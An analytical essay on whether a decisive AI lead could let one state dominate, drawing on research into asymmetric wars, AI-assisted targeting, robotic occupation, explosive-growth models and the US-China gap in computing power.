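| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side | Fought with opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 12% | 6% |
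| 1850–1899 | 78 | 21% | 10% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 35% | 16% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51% | 22% |

He calls an approach direct if it targets the enemy's armed forces, and so its ability to fight, and indirect if it targets the enemy's will. The weaker side's indirect approach is guerrilla war, and the stronger side's is what he calls barbarism, which includes killing civilians and bombing cities to break morale. When both sides took the same approach, the stronger side won 76 per cent of the time. When they took opposite approaches, the weaker side won 63 per cent of the time, and the wars lasted 4.9 years on average instead of 2.7. He thinks the weaker side began to win more often because rich countries spent the decades after 1945 preparing for tank battles in Europe, while rebels from Algeria to Vietnam copied Mao's guerrilla methods.

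His figures suggest that the approach matters, but it explains little of the trend. If weaker sides had always won 24 per cent of same-approach wars and 63 per cent of opposite-approach wars, the growing share of the second kind would have raised their overall success rate from about 26 to 33 per cent. The rate actually rose from 12 to 51 per cent, so something else must have changed as well.

*Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) covers 286 guerrilla wars between 1800 and 2005. Great powers won 81 per cent of theirs before the First World War and 40 per cent after it. Other states saw a similar fall, from 80 to 33 per cent. Because the weaker side used guerrilla methods in all of these wars, the spread of those methods cannot account for the fall.

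Lyall and Wilson blame mechanisation for states' defeats by insurgents. Nineteenth-century armies took their food and fodder from the people around them, often brutally, and so learned who held local power and who resented it. A modern army needs fuel and spare parts from home. It lives on large bases and has fewer infantry to send into villages, so it knows less about who is fighting it and ends up punishing the wrong people. After 1918, moving from the least mechanised quarter of armies to the most mechanised cut the estimated probability of victory by 50 per cent, with a margin of error from 7 to 89 per cent. The estimated reduction was larger when insurgents had both foreign aid and a refuge across the border (87 per cent), and when the state was a foreign occupier (59 per cent). A state's CINC score helped to predict victory before 1918 but not afterwards.

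Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, and Lyall and Wilson count draws the same way in their headline rates. Lyall and Wilson object that his ten-to-one threshold is arbitrary, that he mixes guerrilla wars with conventional ones, and that nobody can measure a side's strategy before the war starts. Their own measure avoids the last problem, but armies acquired vehicles in the same decades that nationalism and mass literacy spread through the colonies, and statistical controls only roughly separate the effects of these changes. Mehrl's *Rage and the Machines* (2023) found no relation between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed in wars from 1989 to 2016, although one might expect mechanised troops to kill more civilians if they could not tell them from fighters.

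Both datasets, like the records of militarised disputes, omit cases where the weaker side gave in before a conflict began, so the win rates probably understate how often strong states got their way.

### Aims and stakes

Patricia Sullivan, another political scientist, sorts major powers' military interventions by their purpose. Some aims, such as seizing territory or overthrowing a government, need only brute force. Others need the target to comply, for example by ending its support for a rebellion. According to *Patricia L. Sullivan*, her Scholars Strategy Network profile, interventions that needed only force lasted 15 months on average, and 75 per cent succeeded. Those that needed compliance lasted 36 months, and fewer than half succeeded.

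The University of Georgia's *Power play* classes the expulsion of Iraqi troops from Kuwait and the overthrow of Saddam Hussein as brute-force aims, and the later effort to quell sectarian violence as one that needed compliance. In Afghanistan, the United States and its Afghan allies similarly drove the Taliban from power in about two months in 2001, then spent almost 20 years trying to sustain a different government. The last American aircraft left Kabul on 30 August 2021, and *Are We at War* calls the outcome a defeat.

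The United States could have sent more troops to Afghanistan and stayed longer. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack 1975) gives the classic explanation of why governments in that position hold back. Insurgents cannot invade the stronger country, so only their own survival is at stake. They fight a total war, while the stronger side treats the war as one policy competing with others for money and support. At the peak of the Vietnam War, American troops there made up less than 0.25% of the American population. In Algeria, the French army destroyed the rebels' network in the capital, but its use of torture helped turn opinion in France against the war, and the French gave up within four years.

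Arreguín-Toft objects that strong states often care intensely about small wars. Britain fought two tiny Boer republics as if its empire were at stake, because it thought the sea route to India depended on the result. He adds that unequal stakes cannot explain a change over time if the difference in power has stayed the same. Both points are fair, but they leave Mack's account of how defeat happens largely intact. Sullivan similarly concludes from her own data that major powers stop fighting when victory would require greater sacrifices than they are willing to make.

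### The Vietnam bombing algorithm

During the Vietnam War, the American military used a computer to score the security of South Vietnamese hamlets, and used the scores to help decide where to bomb. Planners chose places where the insurgents were already gaining ground, so a simple comparison of bombed and unbombed hamlets would be misleading. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, Dell and Querubin (2017) instead used a quirk of the scoring system to measure the bombing's effects.

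The program combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy into a score from 1 (very insecure) to 5 (very secure), then rounded it to the nearest whole number. Dell and Querubin's *Nation building through foreign intervention* explains that Air Force planners saw only the rounded score. They saw a hamlet that scored 2.49 as a 2 and a practically identical one that scored 2.51 as a 3, and they were significantly more likely to bomb the first. Comparing hamlets just below and just above each rounding threshold therefore comes close to an experiment with randomly chosen targets.

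Hamlets on either side of the thresholds were alike before they received their scores. In a 1969 pilot, the military calculated scores by computer but did not circulate them, and falling just below a threshold made no difference that year. Dell and Querubin also found no sign that commanders used the scores systematically to allocate ground troops, so the later differences should reflect the air strikes.

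Bombing strengthened the insurgents. Going from no strikes to the average amount raised the probability that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, when the average probability was 38 per cent. It also made the Viet Cong's political organisation 25 points more likely to be active and the local government 25 points less likely to collect taxes. Any effects on nearby villages were small and tended to go in the same direction, so the insurgents had not simply moved from one place to another. A bombed hamlet also got a worse score the next quarter, which made planners more likely to bomb it again.

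The scores may have been quite accurate, but they estimated where the insurgents were strong, and commanders needed to know where a bomb would make them weaker. A modern targeting system could go wrong in the same way, even with far better sensors. If its developers train it on records of past strikes and later violence, it has to separate the effect of each strike from the reasons for ordering it. It was more than 40 years before two economists did this for Vietnam, with the help of a lucky rounding rule.

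An army could find out much faster by sparing some borderline targets at random and comparing the results after a few months. But its commanders would still have to accept the answer. Arreguín-Toft writes that when the bombing of North Vietnam failed to achieve its aims, the Air Force kept its theory of bombing and blamed how the bombing had been carried out.

The estimates apply to inhabited places near a threshold and to the inaccurate bombs of the time. They do not show the effect of precise strikes on correctly identified fighters. Heavy firepower also does not always backfire. Dell and Querubin cite a study in which Lyall compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled more or less at random with similar villages that had not been shelled. Insurgent attacks fell substantially in the shelled villages.

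### Which causes of defeat AI could remove

Language is the easiest problem to fix, since every soldier can already carry a competent translator on a phone. A new officer could also use a model to learn about a district's old quarrels from its land records, court cases and local news. This would supply part of what foraging armies learned by living among the people, but villagers also have to think it safe to talk, and a translation program can't protect an informer after the patrol leaves. In Vietnam, the US Marines stationed small units inside villages, while the Army in the neighboring region relied on raids and firepower. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets along the boundary between the two and found fewer Viet Cong attacks and warmer attitudes to the Americans on the Marines' side.

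Robots could greatly reduce the casualties that turn voters against a war. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine lists sensitivity to casualties among the main reasons Western campaigns against insurgents fail, along with an unwillingness to make long commitments. But Sullivan found that once a war has begun, the public's fear of the consequences of withdrawal can matter more than the burden of fighting. Casualties may therefore explain fewer defeats than people assume.

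Cheaper operations would help the stronger side endure. Guerrillas hold out partly because they expect the foreigners to go home, and they would have less reason to expect this if staying cost the occupier very little. How much staying costs depends on how cheaply the guerrillas can destroy what the occupier sends.

Identifying insurgents is hard because they are such a small share of the population. In a territory with two million adults, 20,000 of them insurgents, a system that recognises 90 per cent of insurgents and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else would flag 18,000 insurgents and 99,000 innocent people. About 85 per cent of its suspects would be innocent. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1 per cent, it would flag only about 2,000 innocent people, and nine in ten suspects would be insurgents. Better AI and more surveillance might achieve that against people who carry phones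 and use bank accounts, but insurgents would respond by giving up both. Many insurgents are also farmers or students who fight one night a month, so even a person who knew everything about them might hesitate over how to classify them.

AI would do less to deny insurgents sanctuary. Sensors could find camps in mountains and forests, but Lyall and Wilson found no evidence that rough terrain helps insurgents. A border protects them because pursuing them across it may start a war with the state on the other side. American commanders often knew that Taliban leaders were in Pakistan, a nuclear-armed country whose roads the Americans needed for supplies.

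The remaining factor is the target's willingness to comply. A better-informed occupier could offer more attractive terms, make fewer enemies, and perhaps produce more persuasive propaganda. But in the wars Sullivan studied, the people being asked to comply often understood what the stronger side wanted and did not want it themselves.

### AI-supported targeting and drones since 2023

Israel's war in Gaza is the best-documented case of AI-supported targeting. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds checking a name, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases. At that rate, some 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify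 militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

If the report is right, the air force no longer had to wait for analysts to find targets once it had the software. Israel also killed most of Hamas's senior commanders. Yet in January 2025 the American Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, said that Hamas had recruited almost as many fighters as it had lost. When a ceasefire began that October, after two years of war and tens of thousands of deaths, Hamas gunmen were back on the streets in the areas that Israeli troops had left. Most of the hostages who came home alive were released in exchanges that Hamas had agreed to. Israel might have bombed just as heavily without the software, so the war is weak evidence about AI. Still, a nearly unlimited supply of targets did not produce the political result Israel wanted.

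In Ukraine, drones and their guidance software have mostly helped the weaker side avoid losing. Both armies have used millions of drones. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that software guiding a drone over the last stretch, when jamming cuts off its pilot, raised the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Russia has more than three times Ukraine's population and a much larger economy, and strong states usually succeed at aims that brute force can achieve, such as seizing land. Yet Russia captured less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory in 2024.

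In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in lorries and launched them at bomber bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. American officials estimated that the drones destroyed about ten aircraft. The raid was a tactical success, but Russia did not change its war aims.

The AI systems in both wars were far less capable than the best models of late 2026, and neither side in either war came close to the monopoly on AI that a decisive lead would imply.

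### Robotic occupation

A state with such a lead might occupy a country with machines instead of soldiers, which nobody has yet tried. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual gives 20 soldiers or police per 1,000 inhabitants as the usual minimum, which comes to 800,000 for a country of 40 million. The United States never had more than about 170,000 troops in Iraq. If a machine could do one soldier's share of the patrolling and cost $100,000, the whole force would cost $80 billion, less than the United States spent on the Iraq war in 2008 alone. No families at home would be waiting for soldiers to return, and the force would have no soldiers who might refuse to fire on civilians. Nobody can build such a machine at present, but a state that could would face much less of the pressure at home that Mack thought decisive.

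China's treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang shows some of what surveillance can enforce. From about 2017 the authorities combined cameras, checkpoints and phone inspections with software that flagged people for investigation. Researchers commonly estimate that they detained around a million people. The government says terrorist attacks in the region stopped. But China already governed Xinjiang, hired tens of thousands of extra police, and faced no neighbour willing to arm a resistance. A foreign occupier with few people on the ground would have a harder task.

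AI could also change what an occupier needs. Conquerors have usually depended on the local population to farm, mine, pay taxes and staff the offices. If machines did that work, a state could take the land and minerals and ignore the people or drive them out. It could then achieve by brute force alone what once required the population's compliance. Even without AI, terror against civilians has sometimes defeated guerrillas, and Arreguín-Toft predicts that it usually will, because it destroys the support they depend on.

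An occupier that wanted a friendly government or a productive economy would still need people to work willingly. Cameras can catch a man planting a bomb, but they are less useful against an engineer who works slowly or an official who keeps losing files. This would remain a problem unless the occupier could do without such workers.

The usual reply is that AI would also strengthen the weaker side. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), expects the main danger from very advanced AI to be that small groups and individuals gain access to weapons of mass destruction and tools for mass subversion. But cheap drones alone might not expel a robotic army. If insurgents destroyed a tenth of the 800,000 machines each year, replacing them would cost $8 billion a year, which a rich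 state could afford indefinitely.

Attacks on the occupier's own cities would matter more. Mack's argument depends on insurgents being unable to threaten the stronger country at home. If they could release a pathogen there or shut down its power grid, the war would not be limited for either side. The stronger country might withdraw, or fight with much greater determination, as the United States did after the attacks of September 2001.

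Whether the leader or the insurgents fighting it gain more from AI will depend partly on how far the leader's technology spreads. If the most useful systems run on a laptop, insurgents will get them. If they need large data centres, insurgents will have to get access from another state. In Lyall and Wilson's data, outside support for insurgents reduced a government's chance of victory more than any other factor. A rival too weak to fight the leader directly could still make its occupations harder to sustain by giving insurgents that access.

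## Growth models: whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

A state with a large AI lead could afford robotic armies, missile interceptors and long occupations if its economy grew much faster than everyone else's. Faster growth could also widen the power gap without any fighting. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that growth of tens of per cent a year would put the leader's GDP far above its rivals' within a decade. His arithmetic is right, but the argument depends on AI raising growth that far and on most of the gains staying in one country.

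### How AI could raise growth

Most of these arguments concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do, including research. The world's human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, but developers could add automated researchers as fast as they obtain chips and make their models more efficient. If these systems work on AI itself, each generation helps to build the next and progress may accelerate, a process known as an intelligence explosion.

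AI could also do ordinary work. A firm that builds a second factory but can't find more workers gets less than twice the output. If software and robots do the work, the firm can buy them along with the factory, so doubling its investment doubles its output. Once robots also build the robots, power stations and chip factories, the economy can grow as fast as its machines can build more machines, in what is called an industrial explosion.

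*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. In its growth analysis, *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House accepts that AI able to do every human task would bring "absolutely explosive growth", but it estimates only the effects of narrower systems.

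### Growth at a constant rate

Suppose the leader starts with a share *s*₀ of world output and grows at a rate *g*, while everyone else grows at a rate *h*. After *t* years its share *s* satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = [*s*₀ / (1 − *s*₀)] × [(1 + *g*) / (1 + *h*)]^*t*

The left-hand side is the leader's output divided by the combined output of all other countries. It starts at 0.35 for a leader with 26 per cent of world output, about the present American share at market exchange rates. If the leader grows by 20 per cent a year and the other countries by 3 per cent, the ratio rises by a factor of 1.165 every year. It reaches 1, or half of world output, after about seven years, and 9, or nine tenths of world output, after about 21 years.

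The table applies the formula to other growth rates. It uses 35 per cent as a rough guess for the American share in 1945, somewhat above the 1950 share of 27 per cent.

| Leader's growth | Growth elsewhere | Years to 35% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 22 | 54 | 169 |
| 10% | 3% | 6 | 16 | 49 |
| 20% | 3% | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 20% | 15% | 10 | 25 | 76 |

A leader growing at 20 per cent a year while other countries grow at 15 per cent gains share more slowly than a leader growing at 10 per cent while others grow at 3 per cent. An AI boom that reached every country would therefore transform the world economy but might barely change the power gap.

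### Growth that speeds up

Growth rates may not stay constant. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* (Davidson, 2021) notes that income per head in the leading economies has grown steadily for 150 years, but that growth in world output accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years. A common explanation is that larger populations had more ideas, which allowed them to feed still more people. This process stopped when families began to have fewer children as they became richer. AI could restart it, because an economy could turn extra output directly into more AI workers.

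The simplest equation for this kind of growth is

d*Y*/d*t* = *kY*^(1+*b*)

where *Y* is output, *k* is a constant and *b* measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If *b* is zero, output grows at the constant rate *k*. If *b* is positive, the growth rate is *kY*^*b*, which rises as the economy gets bigger. Dividing both sides by *Y*^(1+*b*) and integrating gives

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *t*/*T*)^(1/*b*), with *T* = 1 / (*bkY*₀^*b*)

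Output becomes infinite at time *T*, the blow-up date, which comes earlier for a country that starts with more output. As the leader nears its blow-up date, its output grows without limit, while the second country, whose date is later, still has finite output. The ratio of the two outputs therefore also grows without limit, however small the leader's initial advantage.

In the next table *b* is 1, and the leader starts 10 per cent ahead, growing at 5 per cent a year. The leader's blow-up date is year 20 and the second country's is year 22.

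| Year | Leader's growth rate | Leader's output | Second country's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 20% | 4.4 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 18 | 50% | 11 | 5.5 | 2 |
| 19 | 100% | 22 | 7.3 | 3 |
| 19.9 | 1,000% | 220 | 10.5 | 21 |

For most of the 20 years the gap hardly widens. When the leader's growth reaches 20 per cent a year, a rate no large economy has sustained for long, it is still only 1.4 times as large as its rival. The ratio becomes enormous only in the last months, when the leader is growing faster than any economy could if its growth depended on physical construction.

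No real economy can have infinite output, so something must eventually hold growth to a maximum rate *G*. Both countries reach that rate at the same level of output, but the second gets there *L* years later. From then on they grow equally fast, and the ratio of their outputs stays at *e*^(*GL*). In the example *L* is two years, so a maximum of 20 per cent a year leaves the leader 1.5 times as large as its rival, and 100 per cent leaves it 7.4 times as large. A small initial lead becomes overwhelming only if the maximum is very high or the second country is many years behind.

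### Davidson's argument about trade and diffusion

Tom Davidson returned to the subject in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He starts from the accelerating model with *b* equal to 1 and asks whether its result holds up against several objections. He sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

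Countries that trade with each other share the benefits of scale, so in this model the largest trading bloc grows fastest, even if it doesn't include the largest country. The United States produces a quarter of world output, and would need more than half before it could outgrow a bloc of everyone else. Davidson thinks it could reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would put the American share at about 70 per cent.

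That comparison overstates Britain's rise. By Maddison's estimates, the United Kingdom's own share roughly tripled between 1700 and 1870, so an eightfold rise requires starting earlier or including the empire. If American output tripled relative to everyone else's, the American share would reach half. Britain's rise also took 170 years, during which its rivals copied many of its inventions.

Davidson also considers a bloc of the United States and its allies, which already produces more than half of world output. It is easier to imagine this bloc outgrowing the rest of the world, but the result would be a dominant alliance. The United States would be a unipole within that alliance only if the growth took place mainly on American soil, or if it controlled something its allies could not do without.

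No country can make everything it needs, and the machines that print the most advanced chips all come from one Dutch company, ASML, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Davidson replies that a leader with more than half of world output could accept the loss if everyone else lost the same proportion. If output fell by two thirds everywhere, the leader's share would not change, and at very high growth rates its output would soon recover. But a leader that depended on foreign chip-making equipment would probably lose more than its rivals.

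The objection he finds most convincing is diffusion, the spread of technology to other countries. The leader has to discover new technology, but other countries can copy it, which is how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. He thinks copying AI may be particularly easy. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, a published graph alone helped others reproduce the method. Customers who buy access to a company's model can also train their own models on its answers.

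Trade would spread the physical technology too. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn the most by working with foreign firms, for example by helping German firms build better robots in German factories. If several AI companies competed for the business, the German firms might keep most of the gains. A monopoly could charge more, but the robots would still be in Germany, where they could build the next generation.

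To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales and make the country poorer for a time. Davidson doubts that it would do so against other democracies, unless a small group had seized power. He finds it more plausible that the United States and its allies would shut out authoritarian countries by extending their controls on chip exports. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion.

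A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks the essay overestimates diffusion. Leaks and spies depend on people who know the secrets, and a company staffed by AI systems would have hardly any such people. The commenter expects that even a small nation with a years-long head start could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The argument about secrecy is good for software but weaker for robots and chips, which a foreign buyer can take apart.

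Even a lead of this kind might not last, because other countries would catch up once the leader ran out of things to discover. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its advantage permanent by taking resources in space, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. But a country with 60 per cent of world output might get only 60 per cent of those resources, and the others would have strong reasons to stop it from taking more.

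### A century of progress in a decade

Davidson takes accelerating growth as his starting point. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, try to show that AI research could produce it, using an equation from growth economics:

*g* = *a* × *S*^0.75 / *A*^2.4

Here *g* is the growth rate of technology, *S* is total research effort, *A* is the level of technology and *a* is a constant. The exponent 0.75 means that doubling research effort raises the growth rate by only 68 per cent, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent 2.4 means that once technology has doubled, the same research effort produces less than a fifth of the earlier growth rate, because ideas get harder to find.

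Making progress ten times faster immediately requires 21.5 times the research effort. Because ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow by 40 per cent a year to sustain that pace. Together, these increases multiply research effort roughly 600-fold over a decade.

They think AI could supply far more than that. In 2025 they estimated that efficiency gains let developers run about ten times as many copies of a model of a given ability on the same hardware each year. They also estimated that the hardware itself grew 2.5-fold a year, so the number of copies could grow 25-fold annually. Their conservative scenario assumes fivefold annual growth for the ten years after AI matches human research effort. Research effort would then be about ten million times greater, enough in their equation for more than 300 years of ordinary progress.

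The result depends on the assumption that adding another million researchers always helps. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the case where researchers run out of tasks to do in parallel and have to wait for experiments. A ten-million-fold increase is then only just enough for a century of progress, even if ideas do not get harder to find. If ideas do get harder to find, they concede, "the case no longer seems clear". In the main text they reply that AI could design better experiments, replace some with simulations and get more out of existing data.

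At the equation's normal rate of 1.25 per cent a year, a century of progress raises productivity only about 3.5-fold. If the leader achieved this in ten years while everyone else had an ordinary decade, its share of world output would rise from 26 to about 52 per cent, before counting any extra investment. That would exceed the American share in 1945, but the rest of the world would still matter economically.

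### Simulating a leader and a follower

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma models the opposing effects of diffusion and self-reinforcement. The model tracks the gaps between two blocs in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and the hardware they have to run it. Each gap tends to change on its own, but it also responds to the others, because using AI widely generates experience that improves it, better AI spreads further through the economy, and higher income pays for more hardware.

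A lead can then grow even if AI never improves itself. With plentiful hardware, this happens when

*βρ* > *λ*ₓ*λ*_z

where *β* is the effect of use on quality, *ρ* is the effect of quality on use, and the two *λ* terms are the rates at which the quality and use gaps close when left alone. If both gaps close by 20 per cent a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. With feedback of 0.3 in each direction the left-hand side is 0.09, so the lead grows. With feedback of 0.1 it is 0.01, and the follower catches up.

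Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations over wide ranges of parameter values, and the follower caught up in about 20 per cent of them. Between 39 and 62 per cent of simulations produced a 100-fold income gap within 20 years, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly investment responded. Of these extreme cases, 96 per cent involved AI that improved itself. Without self-improvement, most of the extreme cases came from leaders who reinvested their higher income in hardware.

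These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the parameter values Sytsma chose to simulate. He drew the self-improvement parameter evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, and any positive value means that a lead in quality reinforces itself, so he built an intelligence explosion into five eighths of the simulations. The model also assumes that the blocs make a single product, so it leaves out the trade in different goods that worries Davidson. Sytsma adds that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, many of the gaps that grow without limit in his simulations would instead be very large but finite.

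In Sytsma's model, the follower could restrict the leader's access to chips and supply chains once the leader's income was five times its own. Medium-strength restrictions prevented the 100-fold gap in 68 per cent of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 6 per cent of those with it. A follower that expected an intelligence explosion would therefore have a reason to act before it was sure one would happen.

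The predicted winner depends on a model's assumptions. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the American and Chinese economies. In its simulation, China could catch up with and even partly overtake the United States as the number of AI agents grows.

### Bottlenecks

Growth models often treat output as a single quantity, but production needs many things at once. If AI makes the thinking in a project instantaneous but the other 20 per cent of the work takes as long as before, the project goes only five times faster. Most economists expect such bottlenecks to prevent a large acceleration even after AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who argue that even a brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production, which limits how fast an economy can speed up.

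To outgrow the rest of the world, the leader would have to remove nearly every bottleneck in its economy. At 20 per cent annual growth, it would take 21 years to reach nine tenths of world output, and its economy would become 46 times as large. That would be impossible if even 3 per cent of the work could not be sped up or replaced. The United States uses roughly a sixth of the world's energy, so with unchanged efficiency, an American economy 46 times as large would need more than seven times as much energy as the whole world uses today. Mines, power lines and chip factories now take years to build. Robots could shorten those times, and Davidson has estimated that after AGI, machines could double their own number in about a year, but nobody has built a factory that reproduces itself.

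Reaching 35 per cent of world output requires much less growth. At the same growth rates, it takes less than three years, and the leader's economy grows by only about two thirds. The bottlenecks are therefore strong evidence against one country producing almost everything, but much weaker evidence against a lead wider than America's after 1945.

### Ding and the spread of technology at home

Both Davidson and Sytsma give the inventor of a technology the initial advantage. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that past industrial revolutions favoured the state that spread new technology most widely through its own economy. Germany led in chemistry before the First World War, but the United States overtook the other powers by adopting machine tools across many industries and training large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In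 the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy, but it adopted computers less widely than the United States did and fell back.

Ding's finding rests on three industrial revolutions, each of which took decades, and none of their technologies could help install itself. AI agents might shorten the delay by rewriting a company's software and retraining its staff, but they could not as easily change its regulators or persuade its managers to give up their jobs.

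His argument also complicates Davidson's. An invention raises national output by spreading through the domestic economy, though its spread abroad narrows the leader's advantage. A government that kept its best AI secret to stop foreigners from copying it would also keep it from most of its own firms. It could try to let domestic companies use the system under tight supervision, but each additional user could leak it.

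Several governments hope to grow by adopting AI widely. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US Congress that Chinese policymakers are trying to put AI to use across the economy, not to achieve AGI. According to CFR's *The AI Balance of Power*, middle powers hope that spreading AI will matter as much as inventing it. CFR's *AI's Economic Winners* argues that the countries at the frontier need not gain the most economically. If this strategy works, the rest of the world will grow faster too, and the leader's share of the world economy will rise more slowly.

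Extra output doesn't automatically bring influence. *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, examines how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI emerges, and finds that AGI would not by itself make either of them dominant. A leader that sold AI services abroad could gain leverage over its customers by threatening to cut them off, but the services would also help those customers grow. If it withheld the services to protect its lead, other countries would have a reason to buy from its rival, even if the rival's systems were worse.

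### What would have to be true, and the productivity data so far

Whether the leader passes the American share of 1945 depends mainly on how much faster it grows than everyone else, and for how long. A leader that starts with 26 per cent of world output and grows at 20 per cent a year, while others grow at 3 per cent, would have 29 per cent after one year, 36 per cent after three and 62 per cent after ten. Its share would stop rising once the others matched its growth rate, and would fall if they then grew faster by copying it. The starting share matters too, since a country with 17 per cent would need about six years to reach 35 per cent at the same rates.

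Sytsma estimates a smaller growth advantage in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*. He calculates that fully autonomous AI would add an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual GDP growth compared with AI that only assists workers, and treats this as an upper bound. If only the leader had autonomous AI and grew at 6.8 per cent a year while the rest of the world grew at 3 per cent, it would take about 12 years to reach 35 per cent of world output and 29 to reach half, which would give rivals a long time to respond.

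The productivity figures published so far do not show growth on the scale that the stronger models predict. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour had risen at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, but it was only 1.9 per cent higher than a year earlier, which is close to the long-run average.

Even a lasting rise in productivity growth could come from investment in AI rather than its use. RAND divides growth in output per hour into better-qualified workers, more capital per worker, and a remainder called total factor productivity, which captures improvements in technology and organisation. Spending on data centres raises capital per worker whether or not the AI inside them is useful. A sustained increase in total factor productivity would be better evidence that AI is changing how the economy works, but RAND expects this may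 take time, as it did with earlier technologies. Slow growth now is weak evidence against explosive growth later, because the models that predict explosive growth apply only once AI can do nearly all work, including physical work.

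## How large the present AI lead is

At the end of 2026, the United States leads in AI and China is second, but the size of the lead depends on the measure. American companies have about seven times as much AI computing power as Chinese companies, but their best models are only months ahead. China generates more electricity and installs far more factory robots than the United States.

Because AI chips differ so much in computing power, analysts count them in units of the H100, a chip the American designer Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

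| Scale | United States | China | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI computing power | About 70% | About 10% | Estimate |
| Main chip designer's output in 2026, in H100s | 23 million (Nvidia) | 0.88 million (Huawei) | Estimate |
| A leading data centre, in H100s | About 1.1 million (Colossus 2) | 81,000 (Horinger) | Estimate, partly from satellite images |
| Best model on Epoch AI's index, end of 2025 | 154 | 145 | Test results, with margins of error |
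| Lag of the best Chinese models | – | 6 to 9 months | Estimate |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | Count of reported deals |
| Electricity generated, 2024 | About 4,400 TWh | About 10,000 TWh | Official statistics |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | About 34,000 | About 295,000 | Industry count |

### Computing power and chips

The shares of computing power come from *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) by Colin Kahl, a political scientist and former Pentagon policy chief. CFR gives 75 and 15 per cent for May 2025, but uses a narrower measure, the performance of AI chip clusters. The writer Dan Wang also puts the ratio at about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026. That is not far below the widest ratio in military spending after 1991, which was nine to one between the United States and Britain.

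The gap in chip production is wider. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and models, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also several times as powerful, and *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the ratio in total computing power at roughly 25 to one. The gap is smaller per dollar. Nvidia's B300 performs about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar as Huawei's best chip, and the two may be level in how much data they can move per dollar, which is the limiting factor in some tasks.

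Neither company represents a whole country, since Nvidia sells to customers around the world and Huawei has Chinese competitors. Still, the difference between 7 to 1 and 25 to 1 matters because the stock of chips is growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, chips less than a year old provide about 60 per cent of total capacity. If China added only one twenty-fifth as much capacity as the United States, a ratio of 7 to 1 would become about 12 to 1 after a year and 18 to 1 after two.

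In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range from 36,000 to 141,000. They measured the cooling equipment in satellite images to work out how much electricity the buildings could use, and used Huawei's sales record to infer which chips it had available when each building opened. Only two other Chinese sites they examined seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger.

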